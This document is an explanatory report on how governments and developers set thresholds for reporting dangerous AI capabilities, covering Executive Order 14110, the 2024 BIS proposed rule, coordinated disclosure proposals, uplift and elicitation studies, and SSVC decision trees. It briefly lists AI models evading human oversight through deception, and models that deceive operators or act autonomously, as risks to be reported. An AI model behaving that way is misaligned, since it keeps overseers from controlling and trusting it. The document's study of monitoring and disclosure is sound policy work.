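# How thresholds are set for reporting dual-use AI capabilities to government and acting on them

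## What counts as a finding, a report and a threshold

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before and after release, including for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a weapon. When a test finds such an ability, someone has to decide whether to tell the government, how soon, and whether anyone must restrict the model in the meantime. Thresholds settle these questions in advance by separating results that require a report or action from results that require neither. Governments and developers have set such thresholds since 2023, at different levels and in different units. A badly set threshold harms developers, regulators and public safety agencies in different ways, so they have reason to disagree about where it should be. Any threshold low enough to catch nearly every grave result will also catch many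 harmless ones, which someone then has to read.

### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that could seriously harm public safety or security and may also serve defence. The standard example is the ability to find unknown software flaws. An attacker can use it to break into a power grid's control systems, and the grid's operator can use it to patch those systems first. The term is older than AI. In export control it usually refers to goods with both civilian and military uses, but elsewhere it covers any technology with beneficial and harmful uses.

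In US policy on AI the usual starting point is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), concerns models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety", and it gives three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
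- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using the capability. That clause matters because safeguards can fail, and anyone who steals the model may be able to remove them.

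There is still no standard definition of a dual-use capability. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, described a type of model rather than a capability, and it left "serious", "substantially" and "powerful" for others to interpret. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this order does not define the term.

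### From test result to action

A finding is a piece of evidence, usually a test result, that a model has a dual-use capability. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) describes three roles in handling findings. Finders discover the capability; they may be the developer's staff, outside evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. A coordinator receives reports, sorts them and passes them on. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger or use the capability for protection.

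Suppose a developer's staff are testing a model partway through training, and it breaks into a simulated water utility that no earlier model had breached. The staff rerun the test to rule out a scoring error, then compare the result with the reporting threshold, the line above which a finding must go to government. If the result is above the threshold, they send the coordinator a report that identifies the model, the tests and their results, the computing power behind the model, and the safeguards in place or planned. Kraprayoon and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because the coordinator does not need them and a competitor or spy would want them. The coordinator triages reports, sorting them by urgency, and forwards this one to the agency responsible for protecting infrastructure. That agency checks the result and warns utilities, and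 it may use the model to look for flaws they should patch.

A separate line, the mitigation threshold, determines whether the developer must also hold the model back. Above it, someone has to act on a finding by adding safeguards or restricting access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a definition of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. It describes a capability level, fixed beforehand, at which the existing safeguards leave a meaningfully higher risk and the developer needs to upgrade them. The definition does not mention telling the government, so a developer could cross that line and strengthen its safeguards as promised without informing any agency.

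The threshold for reporting a capability is normally lower than the threshold for restricting a model, mostly because a needless report does less harm than a needless restriction. The report takes some hours of staff time, while the restriction costs the developer revenue and takes a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers. A lower reporting threshold can also give defenders a head start, which they would not have if the first report went out only when a model was dangerous enough to restrict. Developers can get this early warning by designing tests to show when a system is *approaching* a capability threshold, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes. The order of the two thresholds is only a norm, and a developer may reasonably add a simple filter against some minor misuse that no agency needs to hear about.

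### What a threshold can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value. For reporting and mitigation, the quantity can be an input to the model, a measured capability, or harm.

The usual input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. Pending more detailed technical conditions, Executive Order 14110 applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But it predicts danger poorly, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and the count leaves out compute used when the model is running.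 *The California Report* concludes that a compute threshold works best, if at all, as a low-effort first filter. It can be used to identify which developers should look for dangerous capabilities, but not to establish that a model has one.

A threshold on measured capability comes closer to the actual worry. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Nobody can apply such a threshold until there is a model to test and the parties have agreed on the test. Capability is also only a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often neglect context, including the threat landscape. A model with a given score is less dangerous once the likely targets have patched their systems.

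A threshold can be based on harm that has occurred or harm that could occur. Incident reporting, which *The California Report* calls adverse event reporting, starts from harm that has occurred, as when airlines report accidents or doctors report reactions to a vaccine. A major advantage is that regulators don't need to list every danger beforehand. Other rules use the harm a capability could cause, such as a given number of deaths. Kraprayoon and colleagues would escalate threats of hundreds or thousands of fatalities to the President and the National Security Council. Such a rule directly addresses the harm people care about, but it requires experts to agree on a forecast.

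In the water utility example, the capability report can go out before anyone has attacked anything, because it is triggered by what the model did in a test. An incident system would have nothing to record yet. Kraprayoon and colleagues base their case for capability reporting on this earlier warning, which offers a chance to prevent the worst incidents rather than report them afterward. The argument is strongest for harms so large that waiting to learn from the first one would be too dangerous. Incident reports are still useful because they also cover harms that no one thought to test for.

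### Counting misses and false alarms

Three rates describe how well a reporting threshold performs. Sensitivity is the share of grave findings that the threshold catches. The false alarm rate is the share of non-grave findings that developers report. Precision is the share of reports that turn out to describe grave findings.

The figures below are invented. They compare a low threshold with a high one in a year when finders produce 1,020 findings, 20 of them grave.

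| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grave findings reported, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Other findings reported, out of 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Total reports | 118 | 22 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 15% | 55% |

A false alarm rate of 10% sounds tolerable, yet about 85% of the reports under the low threshold are false alarms, because harmless findings outnumber grave ones by fifty to one. If *p* is the share of all findings that are grave, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

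precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When grave findings become rarer, precision falls even if the test and the threshold stay the same. With 10 grave findings instead of 20, the low threshold would yield 109 reports, of which 9 (about 8%) would be grave.

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches six more grave findings and adds 90 false alarms, or fifteen for each extra grave finding. If missing one grave finding is worse than reading fifteen harmless reports, the low threshold is better, provided the coordinator has the staff to read them all. The coordinator can calculate precision from its own files but not sensitivity, because the findings it missed never reached it. A coordinator that adjusts its threshold using only the reports it receives will therefore tend to raise it.

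### Uplift, elicitation and weak tests

All of these rates assume that the tests measure something real, but a test can overstate or understate the danger. For example, a model may recite alarming material that is available in any library. A more relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools already available.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, had non-experts draft attack plans in a controlled exercise. Some had an AI model from the start, others had only the internet and a search engine, and a crossover group planned without the model on one day and revised with it on the next. Subject experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one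 measure the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains tested, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The model would therefore exceed a threshold worded as "gives expert-level instruction" in more domains than it would exceed a threshold worded as "materially improves on public tools".

This is why Gupta and colleagues want evaluators to set the baseline and the decision rule before the study begins, and to separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed determinations. A screening signal might justify a report while the slower study runs, but a burdensome restriction may call for confirmation. In practice, however, developers measure added risk against different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, so one company's "small increase" may not match another's.

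A trial's size also affects what it can detect. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The plans did not differ in viability to a statistically significant degree, but with so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a modest uplift. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about models built since.

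Testers can also miss a capability if they put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through better instructions, added software tools or more time on the task. According to research reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from training with five to twenty times as much compute. A model trained with a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could therefore, with skilled elicitation, perform like one at the compute threshold.

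The best evidence on effort concerns tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Testers cap the number of tokens to save money. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI reported that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model succeeding 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. The larger runs cost about $10 each on average, though a full evaluation needs many of them.

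AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, found that no model it tested could finish a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. More tokens do not help on every task, and on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. But a threshold for cyber capabilities that specifies a score without a token budget is weak, because a developer can stay under it by testing with fewer tokens.

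### Two ways to narrow a threshold

Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested that a common standard could help by "narrowing down thresholds for sending reports to the government and taking mitigating actions". This could mean making the thresholds more exact, so that different parties read them alike, or stricter, so that fewer findings count. The first reading seems more likely because the passage is about giving finders and agencies a common language.

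A threshold can become stricter without becoming more exact, and vice versa. Raising a compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations makes it stricter but no more exact. Replacing "substantially lowering the barrier" with a specified group of users, baseline and statistical test makes the threshold far more exact, but might raise or lower the number of reports.

Making a threshold stricter reduces false alarms but increases missed findings. Making it more exact can reduce both, because under a vague rule a developer who fears penalties may report everything while another who fears publicity reports almost nothing. Parties with opposed interests therefore have more to gain together from exactness than from a change in strictness, which often relieves one side by increasing the other's risk. But an exact rule can fail to cover a danger that its drafters did not foresee.

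*The California Report* recommends starting incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria "risk drowning signal in noise", and revising the criteria as reports come in. This advice applies only partly to capabilities. The public may still learn from the news about an incident that doesn't meet the official criteria, and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects its cases from news coverage. But a test result that doesn't meet the criteria can remain known only to the company.

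## The first US reporting rule and the 2024 proposal to improve it

The first US rule requiring AI developers to give test results to government was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The Act lets the President demand information from companies, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. President Biden used that power in Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's text in the Federal Register defines this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) that has a dangerous capability or could easily be modified to gain one.

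### What companies had to report

The order listed three subjects:

- training runs under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, which are the parameters anyone would need to run it, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

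Of these, only the red-team test results were likely to include findings about a model's capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain or use, discovering and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order's definition of a dangerous model also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but this interim list did not. The interim rule also did not require companies to run tests, so a developer that ran none had no results to report.

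Under the order, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold for biological sequence models was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The government could therefore learn where someone might train a reportable model before the training began.

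The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department better known for export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to email the bureau a notice by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the order's three subjects and any other risks to national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to finish any incomplete answers and 7 days to clarify. A company with nothing new to announce would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. BIS left biological models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations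 to a separate survey.

The reporting burden was light. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks' work for one person.

But the schedule was slow for an early warning. Suppose a developer answers the bureau's spring questions in mid-May, and on 20 May its model does something alarming in a test. The next announcement is due on 15 July. If the bureau sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, so the company could keep the result to itself for 86 days without breaking the rule.

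### A line for companies, with none for findings

The compute threshold determined which companies had to report, but it did not separate serious results from minor ones. Once a company was above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it had to report all its relevant red-team results, whether the model had failed every task or had broken into a simulated power grid. A company below the threshold did not have to report any results, even a successful break-in.

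For a company above the line, this sets the reporting threshold at zero. Sensitivity is 100%, at least for the dangers the company has tested for, but so is the false alarm rate. With *s* and *f* both equal to 1, precision equals *p*, the share of all findings that are grave. In the invented example of 20 grave findings among 1,020, about 2% of the results reaching the bureau would be grave, and its staff would have to pick them out without an agreed test for which findings are grave. Sensitivity is zero for a company below the line.

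An arrangement like this can work while very few companies are above the compute threshold. The bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it expected the number of reporting companies to grow and suggested that updates to the technical conditions might limit the growth. Raising the compute threshold would reduce what officials have to read, but the companies it exempted would no longer have to report even grave findings. A severity threshold would cut the reports that matter least, but officials would first have to define severity.

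Kraprayoon and colleagues also wanted reporting to start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a legal power to change the threshold. They would lower it to 10<sup>25</sup> if better algorithms produced capable models from less compute, or if developers found ways to get dangerous behaviour from models already released. They would raise it to 10<sup>27</sup> if society adapted or if models at the original threshold proved harmless. These reasons are sensible, but each depends on evidence about capability that a compute count cannot provide.

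### The comments and the end of the order

The bureau took public comments until 11 October 2024. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the rule but also wanted companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovery and again in the next quarterly report. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, argued on the institute's behalf that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports.

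Chaudhry defined unforeseen behaviours as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect to result from the activities the company had planned. The deadline therefore depends on whether a capability was expected. A developer that announced a plan to build an expert hacking model and succeeded could wait for the quarterly report, while a developer that built a much weaker hacking model by accident would have to report it within a week. Surprise is some guide to urgency, since nobody has prepared for an unexpected capability. But the definition gives companies a reason to describe their plans broadly, because the more capabilities they say they expect, the fewer they have to report within a week.

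The institute also wanted companies to send raw test data, including anomalous results. Developers usually report averages, which can hide the most important result. A model that produces a working plan for a biological attack only once in 100 attempts has a reassuring average, but an attacker may need only one success. Chaudhry would have accepted the range and distribution of results from companies that could not share the raw data. He also asked for anonymised profiles of the testers, because testers who know little biology may miss a biological danger. Finally, he wanted a confidential channel through which employees could report risks that their company had left out. These additions would help the bureau catch more of the serious findings, but they would also give it much more to read.

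President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bureau does not appear to have finalized the proposed rule. The rescission removed the presidential instruction to use the Defense Production Act to require such reporting, though the Act remained in force.

Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty or the courts might strike it down. The duty was open to legal doubt because it was complicated and had no end date, whereas the government had previously used this part of the Act for limited surveys of the defence industry. They proposed that Congress put the duty into law.

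### Coordinated disclosure

Their memo is a short version of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and is the source of the division into finders, a coordinator and defenders.

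O'Brien and colleagues modeled their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a common practice in cybersecurity. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker prepares a fix before the public learns of the flaw, so that attackers do not get a head start. Under the proposal, finders of dual-use AI capabilities would report them privately to a coordinator, preferably inside government. The coordinator would pass the noteworthy reports to defenders, giving them as much time as possible to respond before the news got out. This can work only if potential attackers do not know about the capability or have no access to a model that has it.

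The comparison with software is imperfect because a software maker can end the danger from a flaw by fixing it, while new safeguards on one model don't reduce the danger from the next developer's model that reaches the same capability. Reporting a capability mostly gives defenders time, so its value depends on whether they use it well.

The proposal identifies four gaps in the arrangements of 2024:

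- An evaluation gap. There were no public standards for which tests to run, experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous, and a test built for one company's model might not work on another's. O'Brien and colleagues leave this gap to others and assume that tests will improve.
- A reporting gap. Companies feared that government would leak their trade secrets, employees had no whistleblower protection, and an independent researcher had no obvious office to write to.
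- A coordination gap. BIS received the mandatory reports, but it had neither the mandate nor the resources to sort them and pass them on at scale.
- A defence gap. Agencies already handled biological and cyber threats, but no agency clearly owned dangers such as a model that deceives its operators or acts autonomously.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that Congress close the coordination gap by creating a single office to receive reports and making reporting mandatory, with deadlines. They cite the rules for cyber incidents as a precedent. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report these incidents within 72 hours, and federal agencies must report them within one hour. They had no firm view on where to put the office. BIS had experience with the reports, but companies might be more open with the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST and not a regulator. Working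 groups would handle the response, each led by an agency with expertise in the danger. If no agency was suitable, the coordinating office would lead the group temporarily.

### Who should receive what

Fear of leaks depends partly on how much each recipient sees. The earlier *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending different kinds of information to different recipients. Only government would receive details of how companies build their models, including architecture, data and training techniques. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

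O'Brien and colleagues are stricter in both respects. They would keep architecture and training methods out of the reports, even those that only government sees, and would share early knowledge of a capability only with the people who need it to respond. They have the better case on training methods, but it is harder to say whether other developers should be told early. A company that learns of a rival's finding can test its own models for the same danger, but it also learns that the capability is achievable and worth pursuing.

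Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard that other developers should hear about and a capability advance that its owner would want to keep secret. They also suggest that biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies might be the best recipients of reports in their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues prefer a single point of entry, so that anyone with a finding to report knows where to send it and companies do not have to deal with several agencies and their different forms. Their design still gets reports to the specialist agencies, but with an extra step and some delay.

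### Why vague definitions cause both too many reports and too few

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The proposal attributes both over-reporting and under-reporting to two legal fears that a vague definition creates.

If a company cannot tell whether a result counts as a dual-use capability, and the law punishes failure to report one, the safe course is to report it. When every company does this, the coordinator receives a mass of marginal results, a problem that has overwhelmed older reporting systems in other fields. Companies may also fear reporting without legal protection. A law may shield companies that report dual-use capabilities, for example by exempting the reports from public records requests or barring regulators from using them as evidence. But a company that reports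 something that turns out not to meet the definition might lose this protection after disclosing a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness.

Both fears can affect the same company. A developer might have fifty unremarkable test results and one that suggests its model can help attack hospital networks. It sends the coordinator all fifty in case one of them counts, since they are safe to share. It sends the alarming one to its lawyers instead, because that result could damage the company if the protection does not hold. The coordinator then gets more irrelevant reports and less warning of real dangers, so precision and sensitivity both fall.

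Someone who gets a model to work out classified information about nuclear weapons may have committed a crime under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, although how those laws apply to AI is unsettled. Checking a capability can itself be illegal, as when a chemist makes a controlled substance to test a model's recipe. The people with the most serious findings may therefore have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. An exact definition would not solve that problem without legal protection for those who report.

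O'Brien and colleagues say that specifying which capabilities pose a "serious risk" will take investment in testing methods and risk modelling, so lawyers cannot produce an exact definition alone. Closing the reporting gap therefore depends on work to close the evaluation gap, which their proposal sets aside.

### When "high" means 10 deaths or 1,000

Under the proposal, NIST would work with companies and researchers to agree on thresholds for escalation. Company staff would then know which results to report and when, and officials would know when to take a report further, up to the National Security Council if necessary. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting SSVC, the decision tree used for software flaws, so that all parties judge a finding by the same features, such as its potential effect on the public and how easily someone could exploit it. They would rate each feature in words, and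 the ratings would determine which action to take.

Ratings in words can hide large disagreements. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one party may use "high" danger to mean about 10 expected deaths, while another uses it to mean 1,000 or more. Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as 10, and a 1% chance of one that kills 100,000 counts as 1,000.

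Suppose a finding implies about 100 expected deaths. If the developer's threshold for "high" is 1,000 and the coordinator's is 10, the developer doesn't report a finding the coordinator would have treated as urgent, and nobody in government knows they disagreed. If the thresholds are reversed, the developer sends an urgent report that the coordinator treats as low priority. The second mistake is discovered when the developer asks what happened to the report, but the first may stay hidden until someone is hurt.

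O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the parties to agree on the rough order of magnitude each word stands for. This is easier than making a precise forecast. Two experts who cannot agree whether a capability implies 60 or 200 expected deaths may still agree that the number is between 10 and 1,000. That agreement would be less useful if the threshold were 100. For many capabilities, experts may also disagree by far more than a factor of three. The parties must also decide who settles disputes over particular findings. In 2024 there was no clear way to resolve a dispute in which an outside evaluator considered a result severe and the company that had hired the evaluator did not.

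### How many reports, and who would read them

O'Brien and colleagues expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and thought an office of 15 people could handle them for about $8 million. Staff would cost $6 million, at $400,000 each, and most of the rest would go to secure systems for receiving and sharing reports. They adapted the budget from the President's 2025 budget request for vulnerability management at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US infrastructure from cyberattacks.

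The proposal bases its estimate of the number of reports on a rough count of finders. It assumes that five to ten companies would each test their models for several capabilities about once a quarter. The proposal does not show its calculation, but five companies testing for five capabilities each quarter would produce 100 reports a year, and ten companies testing for six would produce 240. To reach 1,000, the companies would have to test more often or split their findings into more reports, or many reports would have to come from whistleblowers and independent researchers, whose numbers the proposal does not estimate.

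At the low end of the estimate, each staff member would handle about seven reports a year, at $80,000 per report. At the high end, each would handle 67, more than one a week, at $8,000 per report. An expert could probably assess a well-documented report in under a week, but hardly one that arrived as raw data. If companies tested monthly instead of quarterly, the number of reports from them would triple. The estimate also counts every test, with no severity threshold to screen out harmless results. The budget therefore covers reading nearly everything from a few companies, much as the executive order required, and an agreed threshold could reduce the cost considerably.

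The proposal includes three ways to speed up triage. Trusted finders, such as developers and known specialists, would get an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. The office would tell the public that it wants reports about a small set of serious capabilities, not about AI in general. Everyone would use a standard form.

The form and the publicity require few resources and carry little risk. The signature could save more time, but it means ranking reports by who sent them. That will usually help, since most weak reports would probably come from strangers, but an unknown researcher's grave finding would wait behind a large company's routine result. The coordinator could limit such delays by having someone skim every unsigned report for a few warning signs on the day it arrives.

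### Sudden jumps and small steps

The system was meant to start small. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe its first version as a "fire alarm", better at reacting to large, sudden jumps in capability than to gradual improvement. In mid-2024 they saw no immediate concern that existing models could meaningfully help malicious actors threaten national security, so they thought a lean office would be enough. Congress and the President could fund closer and more continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger.

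Several of the experts interviewed for the longer proposal worried that a fire alarm would miss capabilities that become dangerous through a series of small gains, none of which seems worth reporting by itself. In a hypothetical case, developers must report a model if its success rate on a set of hacking tasks is at least 10 percentage points higher than the previous model's. If five models in a row each improve by 4 points, the rate rises from 20% to 40% without a single report, even though one 20-point jump would have been twice the threshold.

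A fixed threshold of 35% would have flagged the fourth model. This suggests that measuring each model against its predecessor causes part of the problem, and that a coordinator could fix that part without hiring anyone. But a fixed threshold gives no notice of a model at 32%, and defenders may need months to prepare. Continuous monitoring would let them follow the whole increase, but it would require more reports, more staff and closer government involvement in companies' work. Waiting for firmer evidence before starting continuous monitoring also poses a problem, because that evidence may itself consist of small steps that a fire alarm does not record.

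The proposal's first worked example is well suited to a fire alarm. As in the water utility case, a developer's tests partway through training show a large jump in ability, this time in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, the responsible agency, which repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and escalates it to the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and limits how it will be deployed. Over the longer term, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws to patch in several sectors, and policymakers impose security requirements on developers to make models harder to steal. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and tries to use it against American infrastructure, with very little effect.

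Three decisions in this example need a threshold: the developer's to report, CISA's to escalate, and the developer's to limit deployment. The example sets none of these thresholds, and it hardly needs to, because the leap is so large that everyone agrees. It also gives defenders a full year before the hostile state catches up. If that state had caught up in three months, or the developer had spent three months deciding whether the result was reportable, many of the flaws might still have been open.

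In the second, harder example, a developer has released several versions of a biological design tool, and the share of its virus designs that look viable has grown with each one. Academic researchers testing the next version before release get it to produce dangerous designs by adding software around it and training it further. Some of these designs could evade DNA suppliers' screening, which compares orders with known pathogens. If the law requires reporting, the researchers tell the company, which must tell the coordinator. If the law doesn't require it and the company stays silent, the researchers can use a whistleblower channel. Government scientists check the finding in a laboratory. Agencies work with suppliers to improve screening and may ask the developer to restrict access to the tool.

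The tool could have improved gradually, so a threshold based on jumps between versions might never have triggered a report. A compute threshold could also miss it, since a specialised tool may need far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the bureau's proposed rule had left biological models to a separate survey. In this example, the defenders have only six to twelve months before many more people can build a similar model, and some of those people may release it openly.

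## Sorting findings by the action they call for

The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure recommended sorting AI findings with a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for software flaws. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), developed SSVC in 2019. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines what to do and how soon. The outcomes depend on who is deciding. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* distinguishes between suppliers, who write fixes, deployers, who install them, and coordinators, who decide whether a report needs a wider response.

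### CISA's decision tree

CISA (2022) adapted SSVC for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its tree has five decision points.

| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw now | None; public proof of concept; active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker could automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them | No; yes |
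| Technical impact | How much control or information an attacker gains over the affected software | Partial; total |
| Mission prevalence | How far essential functions depend on the software | Minimal; support; essential |
| Public well-being impact | How badly a compromise would hurt people | Minimal; material; irreversible |

The "exploitation" rating describes only the present, so CISA wants analysts to date it. Analysts can usually answer "no" to "automatable" if there is one effective barrier, such as a login, unless attackers can get past it with another unpatched flaw. Public well-being impact is "irreversible" if a compromise would probably kill several people or could bring down a social system such as an election.

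The analyst merges the last two decision points into one value. It is high if the software is essential or the harm irreversible, low if both are minimal, and medium otherwise. That leaves 36 possible combinations, and CISA has assigned each to one of four outcomes:

- **Track** (18 combinations): take no action now, keep the flaw under review, and fix it within standard update timelines.
- **Track\*** (4): fix it on the same timelines, but watch it more closely.
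- **Attend** (10): involve supervisors and fix it sooner than standard timelines.
- **Act** (4): involve the organisation's leaders as well, and fix it as soon as possible.

The response times are relative, with no number of days attached. All four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation.

CVE-2017-5638, for example, is a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. It let attackers run commands on a server by sending it a specially written request, and they were doing so by March 2017. Suppose a state agency used Struts for the website where residents claim unemployment benefits. Exploitation is active, and CISA treats the ability to run commands remotely without logging in as a likely "yes" for automatable. The technical impact is total, and the website directly provides an essential function. These four answers lead to the outcome Act.

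Before the attacks began, the same answers would have led to Attend. The result would also have been Attend during the attacks if Struts had run only on a test server that no essential function or member of the public depended on.

### Why SSVC has no severity score

The older and more common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) sets out its formulas. In version 3, when the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of a number for impact and a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit.

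Very different flaws can therefore get the same score. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash a server scores about 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for ease, which comes to 7.5. A flaw that gives an attacker full control, but only under rare conditions and with a user's unwitting help, scores about 5.9 and 1.6, which is also 7.5. If nobody has exploited either flaw and both affect essential systems, CISA's tree puts the first in Attend and the second in Track\*.

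*Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, part of CERT/CC's work on SSVC, objects to CVSS scores on the grounds that "decisions are not numbers". The scores are accurate only to within about half a point, and the line between "high" and "critical" is at 9.0. A flaw scored 8.9 is therefore about 60% likely to be high and 40% likely to be critical, yet an organisation has to treat it as one or the other. Numbers help most when there is good data and people agree on how to measure, and the paper argues that software security has neither. It also objects that CVSS makes context optional. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, members of the same institute complained that too many organisations read the base score as a measure of their own risk.

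SSVC and CVSS can rank the same flaws in opposite order. In an early trial of SSVC, a flaw in an insulin pump that could let an attacker deliver a dose scored 5.3 on CVSS, while a flaw in finance software scored 8.8. SSVC recommended fixing the pump ahead of the regular schedule and the finance software in the next scheduled update.

A decision tree still contains value judgements. CISA decided, for example, that an actively exploited, automatable flaw with total technical impact and medium consequences belongs under Act. But a critic can identify and dispute that decision much more easily than the weights inside a formula.

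### Do different analysts reach the same answer?

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* tested this on the first version of SSVC. Six analysts independently classified nine flaws, once as the supplier and once as the deployer, using identical information sheets. The evaluation measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

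| What the analysts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system to attackers | 0.48 |
| Mission impact | 0.15 |
| Safety impact | 0.12 |
| Final decision, as deployer | 0.30 |
| Final decision, as supplier | 0.23 |

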